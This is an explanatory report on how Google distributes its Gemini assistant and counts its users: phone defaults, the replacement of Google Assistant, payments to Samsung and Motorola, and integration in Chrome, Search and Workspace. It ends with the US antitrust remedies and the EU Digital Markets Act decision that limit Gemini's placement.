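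The button opens an overlay instead of the full app, so a person can use Gemini every day without tapping its icon. The overlay is a panel on top of whatever is on the screen, where the user can type or speak. Someone watching a YouTube video may see a suggestion to "ask about this video", according to Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app*, and can also add the contents of the screen to a question.

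Opening Gemini by voice takes more preparation. The owner has to turn on "Hey Google" and agree to Voice Match, which builds a model of the owner's voice from recorded clips. The phone then waits for the phrase, checks the voice and sends the request to Google's servers. If a similar-sounding noise activates Gemini and the owner has left on the setting that saves Gemini activity, Google stores the accidental activation and treats it "like normal activations". That rule concerns stored data, not user counts.

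Apart from Voice Match, the user has little to accept. Google says the app may ask for permission to use the microphone, camera or storage, and that it requires a Google Account, 2 GB of memory and Android 10 or later. Most Android owners probably already have an account on the phone, because they need one to download apps from the Play Store.

However, Sissie Hsiao, then head of Gemini, testified in April 2025 that people no longer had to sign in to use the app. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of her testimony, the app's unique users were people who had logged in to a Google account through it. She was discussing the daily figure for October 2024, so Google apparently counted only signed-in users at that time. This is one of the few public facts about how Google counts, but it isn't clear what else those people had to do to be counted, and Google may have changed the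 rule when it let people use the app without signing in.

### Switching it off or choosing another assistant

A phone owner who doesn't want Gemini has to change several settings, because each way of starting it has its own. Google gives separate instructions for the power button, "Hey Google" and the lock screen. Gemini can remain the phone's default assistant even after the owner deletes the app. To change that, the owner opens the list of default apps in the settings and selects another assistant or "None".

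Samsung phone owners can switch the side button back to Bixby. On the Galaxy S26, they can also choose the assistant made by Perplexity, an AI search company. Samsung says they need to download Perplexity, log in and make it the default, and can then open it with the side button or by saying "Hey, Perplexity".

The US Department of Justice called replacing Gemini with Perplexity on Android "onerous", relying on testimony from Perplexity's chief business officer, who had an obvious interest. The steps that Google lists take perhaps a minute. The bigger obstacle is that the device's owner has to know the setting exists and care enough to look for it, while using Gemini requires neither.

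### The removal of Google Assistant

When Gemini arrived on phones in February 2024, switching to it from Assistant was voluntary. Android owners could download the app or accept a prompt in Assistant, and they could switch back. Many had reason to, because early Gemini lacked a lot of Assistant's features.

On 14 March 2025 Google announced that Assistant would disappear from most mobile devices "later this year", ending the choice between Assistant and Gemini on those devices (Marquardt, 2025, *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini*). Marquardt, a product director for the Gemini app, added that millions of people had already switched to Gemini.

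Google missed that deadline. Late in 2025 it moved the work into 2026 to "deliver a seamless transition", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini will replace Google Assistant on Android in 2026*. 9to5Google could not tell whether Google had run out of time or wanted to add more Assistant features to Gemini first. Google then told Android Auto users that Assistant would be available until March 2026, but the option to switch back remained after March.

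Google emailed users the final date on 4 August 2026, a week before it announced the billion. It would begin removing Assistant on 4 September and expected to need "a few weeks to reach everyone", according to the copy of the email in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026). After that, nobody could switch back. The change covered phones and tablets, along with paired Wear OS watches, earbuds, and cars that show Android Auto from a phone.

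Some Assistant users were not affected. Li (2026), in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*, noted that Assistant would continue in cars with Google's software built in, and that the announcement did not yet apply to televisions, smart speakers or displays. Sharma (2026), in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*, reported that people with phones too old for Gemini, or in countries without it, could also keep Assistant for now.

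The removal did go ahead, and it was well under way by the end of September. On 28 September Li (2026), in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*, reported that it "looks to be widely rolling out", which is more cautious than the headline. A day later Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option to switch back to Assistant on phones from Samsung, POCO and vivo, and some Reddit users reported the same. Simons had installed a beta version of the Google app, so phones with the ordinary version may have lost Assistant later. Neither report establishes that Google had finished the removal.

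### How moving Assistant users can raise the count

After switching to Gemini, people could still open it with "Hey Google" or the power button, as they had opened the previous assistant. Google also carried over some preferences and history, such as whom the user had recently called or messaged, according to *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*. For someone who mostly sets alarms and calls relatives, very little changes except which product responds.

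Suppose 100 people own Android phones. Forty of them give Assistant a voice command at least once a month, and 15 of those 40 also use Gemini. Another 10 use only Gemini, so Gemini has 25 monthly users. If Google then sends all the voice commands to Gemini, Gemini's monthly users double to 50, even though nobody has changed what they do or chosen to switch.

This made-up example can show only the direction of the effect, and it assumes that Google counts voice commands. It also leaves out people who may give up on voice commands or turn Gemini off because Assistant worked better for them. Simons reports that some users found Assistant more reliable for controlling smart homes, and that Gemini lacks Assistant's offline commands.

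In October 2024, Google estimated how many million users it could add by upgrading Assistant to Gemini, but the public version of the US Department of Justice filing leaves the number blank. Google has not since disclosed how many of its billion users came from Assistant.

The Gemini app's monthly users almost quadrupled between October 2024 and March 2025, while Google was upgrading Assistant users to Gemini and Samsung was switching the side button on its phones to Gemini. Both changes probably helped, but interest in chatbots was also growing quickly, and no public data shows how much of the growth came from each.

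The shutdown of Assistant cannot explain the billion monthly users, because Google announced that figure more than three weeks before the shutdown began. Only the earlier stages, when people accepted an invitation or bought a phone with Gemini preset, could have contributed. The shutdown may have added more users in September and October, but the "1B+" that Alphabet reported at the end of October is too rounded to show whether it did.

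### What the voice figures measure

Google reported in August that 63% of users talk to Gemini, but the share of requests that are spoken could be much smaller. If 100 people each type 20 requests a month and 63 of them also speak one, only about 3% of the requests are spoken.

63% of a billion monthly users would be about 630 million people. They can't all be former Assistant users, since people also talk to Gemini on iPhones. Google did not separate short commands from long spoken conversations, or give the period in which someone had to speak to be counted. The figure could reflect a large audience that treats Gemini as a voice assistant or one that likes talking to a chatbot.

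Gemini can operate more than 40 other Android apps, but Google did not say in August how many people use this feature. The feature makes it harder to distinguish a phone assistant from a chatbot, because people may use the same button to ask Gemini for a simple task, such as setting a timer, and a more complex one, such as booking a ride.

### What Google pays Samsung

Much of what is public about Google's deals with phone makers comes from a US trial in April and May 2025. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google broke antitrust law by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The 2025 trial was held to decide the remedies, and the Justice Department wanted a ban on such payments to also cover Gemini.

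Google vice president Peter Fitzgerald testified that Google has been paying Samsung since January 2025 to preinstall Gemini, Nylen reports in *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs*. According to Nylen, the contract runs for at least two years. The US Department of Justice describes it as a three-year agreement that includes an optional one-year extension, which also makes the minimum term two years.

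Samsung earns money only on phones that meet the contract's conditions:

- The Gemini app must be preinstalled and have a place in the app tray, either in alphabetical order or next to the Play Store.
- The power button and the wake phrase must open Gemini by default.
- Google may choose other ways of starting Gemini to offer during setup.
- The phone must include Gemini Nano, a small AI model that runs on the device itself.

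The last condition may also make it harder for rivals to put their own models on the phone. According to the Department, a typical phone had enough memory for only one such model.

Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly amount, which can shrink if people use Gemini less than the contract requires. It also pays a bounty for each premium phone that a customer in the United States activates. Samsung gets a percentage of Gemini's subscription and advertising revenue from the qualifying phones too, although the app had no advertisements at the time of the trial.

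Because the monthly payment is linked to usage, Samsung has a reason to want its customers to use Gemini, not just own a phone that includes it. The contract presumably also defines what counts as use, but that definition is not public and may differ from the one Google uses for its figure of a billion monthly users.

The amounts are not public either. A Justice Department lawyer called the fixed payment an "enormous sum of money" in court, but he was arguing for a ban. A better clue is a Google presentation from September 2024, which showed an operating loss of $2.8 billion over three years on a Samsung deal for Gemini. Google prepared it before the contract took effect, so the final terms may differ. The operating loss also depends on revenue and other costs, so it doesn't show how much Google would pay Samsung. Still, it suggests Google was considering losing more than $900 million a year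 to get Gemini onto Samsung phones. For comparison, Nylen reports that Google paid Samsung $8 billion between 2020 and 2023 to make Search, the Play Store and Assistant the defaults.

Google expected preinstalling Gemini to bring in users. In a March 2024 email that the US Department of Justice published as an exhibit, a Google partnerships director wrote that preinstalling the app would "drive upper funnel utilization which will drive conversion". This meant that more people would try the app and some would then pay for a subscription.

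### Motorola and the phone carriers

Google made its deal with Motorola earlier, in June 2024. Motorola agreed to preinstall Gemini on certain phones and put it on the default home screen, which owners see first, in return for a bounty on Gemini subscriptions. Under the contract, which the US Department of Justice also published, if a carrier objected to the placement, Motorola was to refer the carrier to Google.

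Under a separate marketing agreement, Google paid Motorola to promote Google's services, especially Gemini. With narrow exceptions, Motorola could not use the money to promote rival assistants. Around February 2025, the two companies signed another agreement to fund Gemini marketing.

Carriers also have a say in which apps come on the phones they sell. In June 2024 Google was asking Verizon to preload Gemini on Android phones whose makers had not already agreed to do so. The US Department of Justice cites this request but no signed contract with Verizon for Gemini. AT&T wanted Google to treat Gemini as a route to search, which could have earned the carrier a share of the revenue, but Google declined for the time being.

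### Could rivals get the same place?

Google replied at the trial that its contracts left room for competitors. *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial* (Montoya, 2025) reports Fitzgerald's testimony that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity were in talks with the same phone makers and carriers, and that their assistants could all be on the same phones. According to Nylen, Fitzgerald also said that Samsung was free to add other AI services and had received competing offers from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

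The Justice Department answered that this freedom was very new. On 16 and 17 April 2025, days before the trial opened on 21 April, Google had sent Motorola, AT&T and Verizon letters waiving restrictions on other assistants. Before the letters, Microsoft had dropped a plan to preinstall its Copilot assistant on Samsung phones after Samsung said the plan would violate a search contract with Google. Microsoft also believed that Google had offered Motorola money to cancel a Copilot deal.

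Assistants on the same phone can also differ in how prominently they are placed. Perplexity's deal with Motorola gave it a spot on the second screen, but no wake phrase or default assistant role. A Microsoft witness testified that distribution without default placement "isn't enough to have user adoption". Both companies compete with Google, but Google's contract with Samsung supports their point, because Google pays for the power button and the wake phrase as well as the app.

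Google's prediction has partly come true since the trial. Samsung built Perplexity into the Galaxy S26 in 2026, and owners can choose between it, Bixby and Gemini in the settings, as Android Authority reported. Perplexity also has its own wake phrase and can use the side button, which it could not get from Motorola a year earlier.

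## How do Chrome, Search and Workspace bring people to Gemini?

Google has also built Gemini into Chrome, Search and its Workspace office programs, so people can use it there without opening the Gemini app. Chrome is the most closely connected to the app. People who use Gemini in Search mostly stay in Search. Workspace gives employees Gemini inside Gmail and Docs, and often access to the app as well.

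### The Gemini panel in Chrome

On a computer, Chrome has an "Ask Gemini" button at the top of the window. The first time someone clicks it, they have to opt in by following on-screen instructions, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. After that, the button opens a panel beside the web page, where the user can type or speak. Gemini can read the page in the current tab unless the user stops sharing it, and the user can share other open tabs too. For example, someone who shares tabs from three hotel websites can ask which hotel is cheapest without copying anything.

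Opting in also adds Gemini to the menu bar on a Mac or the system tray on Windows, with a keyboard shortcut. A person who tried Gemini once on a web page can then also start it outside the browser. People who don't want the button in Chrome can right-click to unpin it.

The panel keeps the user on the web page, but Google seems to regard it as a way to access the app. *Use the Gemini in Chrome AI browsing assistant, now generally available* (2025), a Google notice to Workspace customers, refers to "access to Gemini app through Gemini in Chrome". The panel also shows the user's recent Gemini chats. These details make it more plausible that the billion users include people who only use the panel, although Google wrote the notice to explain data protection, not user counts.

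Chrome also has a shortcut to the Gemini website. In a help page from March 2025, Google told users to type "@gemini" in the address bar and press Tab or Space. It said they could not make Gemini their default search engine, so queries typed without the shortcut still go to a search engine.

Google has used its home page to advertise Gemini in Chrome. In April 2026 it urged Microsoft Edge users to get AI help "without switching tabs", according to Windows Report's *Google's Gemini in Chrome Promo Takes Dig at Copilot*. The promotion linked to a page about Chrome's AI features. Google had earlier encouraged Chrome users to try Gemini.

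### Chrome on Android and availability by country

Gemini in Chrome started in the United States and reached Canada, India and New Zealand in March 2026. It came to Australia, Japan, Indonesia and other Asia-Pacific countries in April, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini in Chrome rolling out to Asia Pacific* (2026). Latin America, Africa and the Middle East followed in June. In *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*, Dsilva (2026) announced the British desktop launch on 14 July and said iOS would follow a month later.

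The main gap in Gemini in Chrome's availability is the European Union. Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* noted in June that nearly every region had the feature except Europe. By August, Google listed the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Serbia as supported, but no EU member state. Language can't be the obstacle, because the panel already works in Danish, Polish, Greek and many other EU languages. Most Gemini users in the EU must have come to it another way, such as through an Android phone or the website.

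The Gemini overlay on Android could already summarise a page open in Chrome when Google announced in May 2026 that it would add a Gemini button to the browser itself, next to the address bar (9to5Google, *Chrome for Android adding full Gemini integration and auto browse*, 2026). The button became available to all Android users in the United States on 18 August (Dsilva, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, 2026). By 7 October Google was extending it to India (Cubbins, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*, 2026).

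"All Android users" is a slight exaggeration, because the phone needs Android 12 and 4 GB of memory, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Now Available on Android in the US*. The Gemini app requires less. As on a computer, users have to opt in the first time. The chat then appears in a box floating over the page.

The US launch came a week after Google announced its billion users, so Chrome on Android cannot have added many people to that figure. It may not add many later either, because most people with a suitable phone can already open Gemini with the power button.

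### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google adds AI Overviews to the results of some ordinary searches without people asking for them. People usually have to open AI Mode themselves, such as by clicking its button on Google's home page. In January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide, as it announced in *Just ask anything*.

By May 2026, as Pichai reported, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion.

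During 2026 Google connected AI Overviews with AI Mode. From January, people could ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which kept the context of the first question. Google made this available worldwide on computers and phones in May, according to its *A new era for AI Search*. 9to5Google reported that tapping "Show more" on the results page also leads into AI Mode. By July Pichai was describing the two as "one seamless Search experience".

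This makes AI Mode's user figure harder to interpret. Someone who taps "Show more" just to read the rest of a summary may arrive in AI Mode without meaning to use a chatbot. So may someone who opens an AI Overview shared by a friend, because the link opens in AI Mode, according to Google. Pichai did not say whether the figure includes everyone who arrives there or only those who ask something.

The follow-up questions introduced in January may have helped AI Mode reach its first billion. The worldwide change in May could not have, because Google announced it on the same day as the milestone.

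### Does Search send people to the app?

Search does not seem to send many people to the Gemini app. The follow-up box in an AI Overview leads to AI Mode, and Google's home page mostly promotes AI Mode too. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google added boxes with tips and news about AI Mode below the search box in May 2026. In August some users saw new buttons for creating images, asking about files and brainstorming, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons* (2026). People also use the Gemini app for these tasks, but the buttons are part of Search.

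Google has also brought features from the Gemini app to AI Mode. In July 2026 it began letting US users connect other services to AI Mode, as they already could in the app (Mistry and Araújo, 2026, *Connect more of your apps to Search*). Pichai told investors that Personal Intelligence, which uses a person's own information to tailor answers, works in the app, AI Mode and Chrome. As AI Mode improves, people using Search have less reason to open the Gemini app, so Search may even be keeping the app's user count down.

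Google's search app for iOS once had a more direct link to Gemini, a switch that opened it. Google removed the switch in February 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google iOS App Drops Gemini Toggle* (2025). After that, iPhone owners had to use the separate Gemini app. Some probably installed it because of the change, and others may have stopped using Gemini.

### Gmail, Docs and work accounts

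People can use Gemini in Gmail and Google Docs without the Gemini app. A Gemini button opens a panel beside the email or document, where the user can ask for a summary of a long email thread or a new version of a paragraph. The answer appears in the same window. In May 2026 Pichai also announced Docs Live, which turns spoken thoughts into a document and was due to reach paying subscribers that summer.

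The app can also use information from Gmail. Its Daily Brief feature writes a short morning summary of a person's inbox, calendar and task list. This gives people who keep their email and calendar with Google a good reason to open the app every day.

Companies used to pay extra for Gemini in Workspace. In January 2025 Google included it in its Business and Enterprise plans and raised their prices. Business Standard, for example, went from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual contract. A company that only wanted email and documents also got Gemini for its staff.

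Employees can also sign in to the Gemini website with their work account if their company's administrator allows the Gemini app. Google noted in October 2025 that not every Workspace edition included the app as a "core service", meaning one that the main Workspace contract covers.

The Gemini panel in Chrome works only if the Workspace administrator allows both the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome, as Google's *Gemini in Chrome* explains. The panel is on by default for all Workspace plans unless the administrator has already turned off one of those settings, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more languages and regions* (2026). Many employees therefore have the panel because their company hasn't turned it off. Administrators can also give access, under consumer terms, to staff whose Workspace edition doesn't qualify.

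### One Google account

The Google account that someone uses for Gmail, YouTube or an Android phone also works for Gemini, so they don't have to choose a password or confirm an email address. If they are reading Gmail in a browser and go to the Gemini website, they are normally signed in already. Chrome still asks them to opt in before they use its Gemini panel.

Already having a Google account probably matters most after the first visit. By April 2025 people could try the Gemini app without signing in, but an account lets them return to old chats and connect Gmail or Google Photos. Google's existing customers can do both without registering for anything new.

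### Subscriptions, student offers and phone plans

Google's three consumer AI plans, AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra, cover more than the Gemini app. In the United States, for instance, AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers can have Chrome carry out tasks such as booking a parking space. The plans also include online storage, so a person who needs more room for photos may end up with a Gemini subscription.

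Google has not published how many people pay for these plans. Pichai reported 350 million paid subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026, but that number covers all of Google's subscriptions, and he named YouTube and the storage service Google One as the main drivers. Rijo noted that Alphabet's October results also gave no figure for AI subscribers.

Google has given many plans away:

- **Students, 2025.** In August 2025 Google offered 12 months of AI Pro to students aged 18 or over in the United States, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. They had to sign up by early October.
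- **Jio customers in India.** In October 2025 Google and Reliance, the owner of the mobile operator Jio, announced 18 free months of AI Pro. The offer began with customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, and Jio opened it to all ages on those plans a few weeks later.
- **Students, 2026.** In August 2026 Google offered one free year of a Google AI plan to eligible college students "around the world", according to Google.

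The free years from the 2025 student offer ran out in the late summer and autumn of 2026. The first Jio customers have free access until about the end of April 2027, so most of them have not yet had to decide whether to pay for Gemini.

These offers raise the user count less than their size suggests. The Gemini app has a free version, and many people who accept a free plan probably used it already. They may use Gemini more afterwards, but they were already in the monthly total. An offer adds a user only if it leads someone new to use Gemini, or keeps someone using it who would otherwise have stopped.

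### The October 2026 cut for free accounts

On 9 October 2026 Google began removing access to Flash and Pro from personal accounts without a paid plan, leaving them with Flash-Lite, the lightest of the app's three model types. Google was to tell AI Plus subscribers by email when their own change would take effect. The table combines the new rules with the usage limits Google introduced in May, both from Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*.

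| Plan | Models | Usage limit compared with a free account |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flash-Lite | Same |
| AI Plus | Flash-Lite, Flash | 2 times |
| AI Pro | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 4 times |
| AI Ultra | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 20 or 80 times, depending on the subscription |

The limits are based on how much computing a person uses, so a long chat or a video uses up more of the allowance than a short question. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly maximum.

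Free users now see only an "Auto" option and can no longer choose a model, according to *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026). Google also gave everyone a new setting for how much effort the model puts into an answer, but higher settings use up the allowance faster.

Rijo reported that Google's help pages did not explain the cut. The obvious possible reasons are to save computing power and sell subscriptions. The cut may also make Search more attractive than the app to people who don't pay. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode for everyone in May, so unless that has changed, people who don't pay probably get a stronger model in Search than in the app.

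The cut may have little effect on the monthly user count. Someone annoyed by weaker answers might go from using the app daily to weekly, and would still count as a monthly user. Alphabet's rounded October figure, published less than three weeks after the change, would not show a small fall.

### Why the user figures cannot be added together

Suppose Maria searches for a recipe and reads the AI Overview. She taps "Show more", which opens AI Mode, and asks about a missing ingredient. Later she uses the Gemini app to plan a trip. If Google counts each of these as use, she is one user of AI Overviews, one of AI Mode and one of the app, so adding the three figures would count her three times.

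TechWyse's *Google Redesigns Search Box With AI-Powered Interface* made this mistake with the two Search figures, reporting a "Combined Scale of 3.5 Billion Users" for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Adding the Gemini app's billion users would bring the total to 4.5 billion. About six billion people use the internet, more than a billion of them in China, where the government blocks Google's services. It is hard to believe that Google reaches about 90% of internet users outside China with these three products.

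The correct calculation subtracts the overlaps:

People = app + AI Mode + AI Overviews − (app and AI Mode) − (app and AI Overviews) − (AI Mode and AI Overviews) + (all three)

Each bracket is the number of people who used everything named in it during the month. The last bracket is added back because the three subtractions remove people like Maria one time too many.

Google has not published the overlaps, but a rough estimate is possible. AI Mode is part of Search, so nearly everyone who uses it in a given month probably also sees at least one AI Overview. The two features together would then have about 2.5 billion users, rather than the 3.5 billion their separate counts add up to. If 70% of the Gemini app's users also saw an AI Overview that month, the app would add its other 300 million users, for a total of about 2.8 billion. The 70% is invented, but even with no overlap between the app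 and AI Overviews, the total would be about 3.5 billion.

All of these numbers could also be higher than the actual number of people, because Google may count someone more than once if they search without signing in.

Far more people encounter Gemini models than the one billion who use the app. AI Overviews alone had about two and a half times as many users as the app, some of whom may never have heard of Gemini, and other people use the models only in Google's other products or another company's software. Their use ranges from glancing at a two-line summary to working with Gemini on a document all afternoon.

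## What have courts and regulators ordered about Gemini's placement?

A US court has limited the deals Google can make to get Gemini onto phones. The order came in the search monopoly case and covers devices sold in the United States. The European Commission has ordered Google to let rival assistants use Android features that Gemini already uses, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets conduct rules for the largest digital companies. Neither order removes Gemini from anyone's phone.

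### How a search case came to cover Gemini

The Justice Department sued Google over its search contracts in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. AI chatbots hardly figured in the first trial. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in his remedies decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September, that no witness at that trial said chatbots posed a near-term threat to search engines. At the second trial, in spring 2025, the first witness discussed that threat.

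The US Department of Justice argued that the Gemini app was a new "search access point", a place where people can start a search. At the time, some Gemini answers had a "G" button that led to related searches and from there to an ordinary Google results page. According to the Department, Nick Fox, the head of Google Search, testified that he would call the app an access point if people could use it to send a query to that results page.

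If the court restricted only search deals, Google could pay phone makers to install Gemini and reach searchers that way. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, said one "could imagine" this, according to *DOJ Google Antitrust Case Wraps With Generative AI in Spotlight* (Alba and Nylen, 2025). Google already had such a deal with Motorola.

The Department also argued that Google was spreading Gemini with the same kind of contract it had used for search. Its best evidence was the "Android Commercial Incentive Agreement", a plan that Google considered in 2024 but never carried out in the United States. The plan would have made a phone maker's share of revenue depend on requirements for Search, Chrome and Gemini together. Google paused it in early August 2024, the month Mehta ruled its search contracts illegal. Google said in a document that September that it still believed in the principles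 behind the plan. The ruling was enough to stop Google from bundling Gemini with its older products, at least for a while.

OpenAI supported the Department's case. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified that the company had been "existentially worried" about Google locking it out of phones, and had made a deal with Apple for that reason. But he said that most people reached ChatGPT through OpenAI's own website and apps. ChatGPT had become the leading chatbot without a default place on Android, which weakens the argument that rivals can't succeed without one.

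### Google's case that AI is competitive

Google replied that AI assistants were a separate and fiercely competitive business. Its lawyer John Schmidtlein said in closing arguments that AI companies "are not trying to out-Google Google", according to Axios' *AI looms large as judge weighs remedies in Google Search antitrust case*. The Department's lawyer, David Dahlquist, agreed that products such as Claude and Perplexity fell outside the search market at issue, though he expected that to change.

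Mehta, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, accepted much of Google's description of the AI business, finding it "highly competitive", with plenty of capital, frequent new entrants and no lasting leader in quality. Gemini was used far less than ChatGPT. OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024 and Gemini's at 7%. Google estimated that on 28 March 2025 people sent Gemini roughly 140 million queries, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and over 200 million for Meta's assistant. These were the figures Mehta had, but Gemini has since almost tripled its monthly users.

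He also found that Gemini sent little traffic to Search. Sissie Hsiao, then head of Gemini, testified that people "very rarely" clicked the "G" button. She considered it a product failure if a person still had to search after asking Gemini.

Mehta included Gemini in the remedies anyway. He reasoned that chatbots and search engines both answer questions on a wide range of subjects, so chatbots could eventually threaten Google's dominance in search. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive whom Google called to testify, said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI chatbots. There was also a precedent in the Microsoft antitrust case two decades earlier, when a court extended its remedies to newer technology that had played no part in the finding against the company.

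Google had conceded that the court could restrict how it distributed the Gemini app, and its own proposal included some restrictions. The parties still disagreed about how strict the restrictions should be.

### What Google may still do

Mehta refused the payment ban the Department wanted because he thought cutting off Google's money would seriously harm phone makers, carriers and browser companies, and in some cases cripple them. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a screen for choosing between services.

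Google can therefore keep paying for Gemini's place on phones, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, entered on 5 December 2025, limits the conditions Google can attach to those payments. The table applies the rules to some offers Google might make for phones sold in the United States.

| What Google might do | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a phone maker for one year to put Gemini on the home screen | Yes | The court did not ban payments |
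| Sign the same deal for two years | No | Deals must end within a year |
| Pay for the power button only if Gemini also gets the wake phrase | No | Payment for one placement can't depend on another |
| Pay a phone maker to leave ChatGPT off its phones | No | Google can't pay partners to exclude rivals |
| License the Play Store only if the phone carries Gemini | No | Google can't tie its apps to Gemini |
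| Preinstall Gemini on its own Pixel phones | Yes | The court did not ban Google from favouring its own products |

The rule about separate placements applies to each individual device, and two phones of the same model count as two devices. Suppose a phone maker wants the power button to open Gemini on its cheap phones and Perplexity on its expensive ones. Google can pay for placement on the cheap phones or decline to, but it can't make that payment conditional on Gemini getting the button on the expensive ones too.

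Apple and browser companies have similar protection. If Google pays Apple to make Gemini the default in Safari, it can't make the payment depend on Gemini also being the default in Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The contract must let Apple promote other AI products. The government first proposed looser terms for Apple because it misunderstood what Mehta intended, and it rewrote them after he corrected it at a hearing.

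The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* describes the September decision as a ban on "exclusive contracts" for products including the Gemini app. That is a fair summary of the decision, but it is less precise than the judgment. When the government later asked for a clause against "any exclusive contract", Mehta left it out as too vague to enforce, so Google is bound by the list of specific prohibitions instead. A phone maker can still choose only Gemini, provided Google hasn't made that a condition.

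The judgment also does not restrict many of the other places where Gemini appears. It covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. The Gemini app plainly qualifies, but Mehta chose this wording partly to exclude AI features that serve other purposes in programs such as Gmail and Google Photos. He also rejected a ban on self-preferencing, so Google can keep promoting Gemini inside Chrome.

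The judgment also lets AI companies that qualify get some of Google's search index and user data, and show Google's search results in their own products for up to five years. This could make rival assistants better at answering questions about current events, but it doesn't improve their placement on phones.

### The one-year limit

Google wanted contracts of several years that partners could leave annually without a penalty, while the government wanted every contract to end after a year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a second opinion issued with the judgment, sided with the government. Judge Mehta wrote that Google's search partners had tended to renew without seriously considering alternatives, and that with a fixed end date, competitors would know when to prepare a bid. The government also feared that Google would find ways to discourage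 partners from leaving, for example by raising its payments each year.

The judgment affects Google's multi-year contract with Samsung. Samsung can leave the contract once a year, an arrangement Mehta considered inadequate, and payment depends on several placements at once. Neither term appears to comply with the judgment, so Google presumably had to change them for phones sold in the United States. The contract is worldwide, but the judgment does not require changes elsewhere.

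Under the September decision, the restrictions begin 60 days after the court enters the judgment and last six years, so they will run from early February 2026 to early 2032 unless an appeal changes them.

### Could Google tie Gemini to Maps and YouTube?

The two sides disagreed about Google's other apps when they turned the September decision into the text of a judgment. Google accepted that it could not require phone makers to take Gemini as a condition of a licence for Search, Chrome or the Play Store, but it left its other apps out of that clause. Mehta called the omission a "semantic head fake" because it would have let Google withhold Google Maps from phone makers that did not take Gemini.

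At a hearing on 8 October 2025, Google confirmed that it wanted this freedom for both Maps and YouTube. It argued that neither app was a monopoly product and that Gemini had no market power. It also said that Microsoft already tied its Copilot assistant to other applications, so a ban would put Google at a disadvantage.

Mehta rejected all of this. He wrote that nobody had presented evidence that Microsoft did so, and that the remedies were not meant to keep Google on equal terms with its competitors anyway. He thought Google's version would let it repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. The final judgment says that Google can't make a licence for the Play Store "or any other Google application", including Maps and YouTube, depend on Gemini.

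In the same opinion, Mehta also closed a gap in Google's draft, which banned only agreements that contained a forbidden condition. Google could then have refused to license an app to a phone maker that didn't want Gemini, without writing the condition down. Google said it would not do this. Mehta answered that it should then have no problem with a rule against it, and adopted the government's wording, "Google shall not condition".

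In one concession to how Google builds its software, the company may ship the Search app, Google Assistant and Gemini in a single installation package, as long as the phone maker can switch off access to any it doesn't want to license.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the enforcers asked the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the finding that Google monopolised search but reverse the decision that lets it keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states want Google banned from paying to be the default search engine. They argue that it would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past misconduct, as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

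Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. It argues that phone makers chose Google because it was better, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (October 2026).

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal matters most for Gemini if Google wins outright, because the restrictions on Gemini exist only as a remedy for the search monopoly and would lose their legal basis if that finding were overturned. The effect of a win for the enforcers is less clear. They describe their request in terms of search payments, and a ban on those might leave Google free to pay for Gemini's placement.

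### The European decision on Android

The European Commission opened its proceedings on 27 January 2026 and issued its decision on 16 July. The decision covers what a rival assistant can do once it is on the phone, whereas Mehta's judgment mostly covers what Google can ask of phone makers.

The DMA already required Google to give other companies free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. Because companies can disagree about what this broad duty requires for a particular feature, the Act lets the Commission spell out the steps Google must take. It does this through specification proceedings, which it is supposed to finish within six months. The resulting decision is not a finding that Google broke the law, and it carries no fine. If Google then fails to comply, the Commission can open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

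Under the Commission's decision, Google must let rival assistants use wake words on equal terms with Gemini. Without a wake word, a user has to pick up the phone and open the assistant. Perplexity got its own wake phrase on the Galaxy S26, but Samsung arranged that for its own phones.

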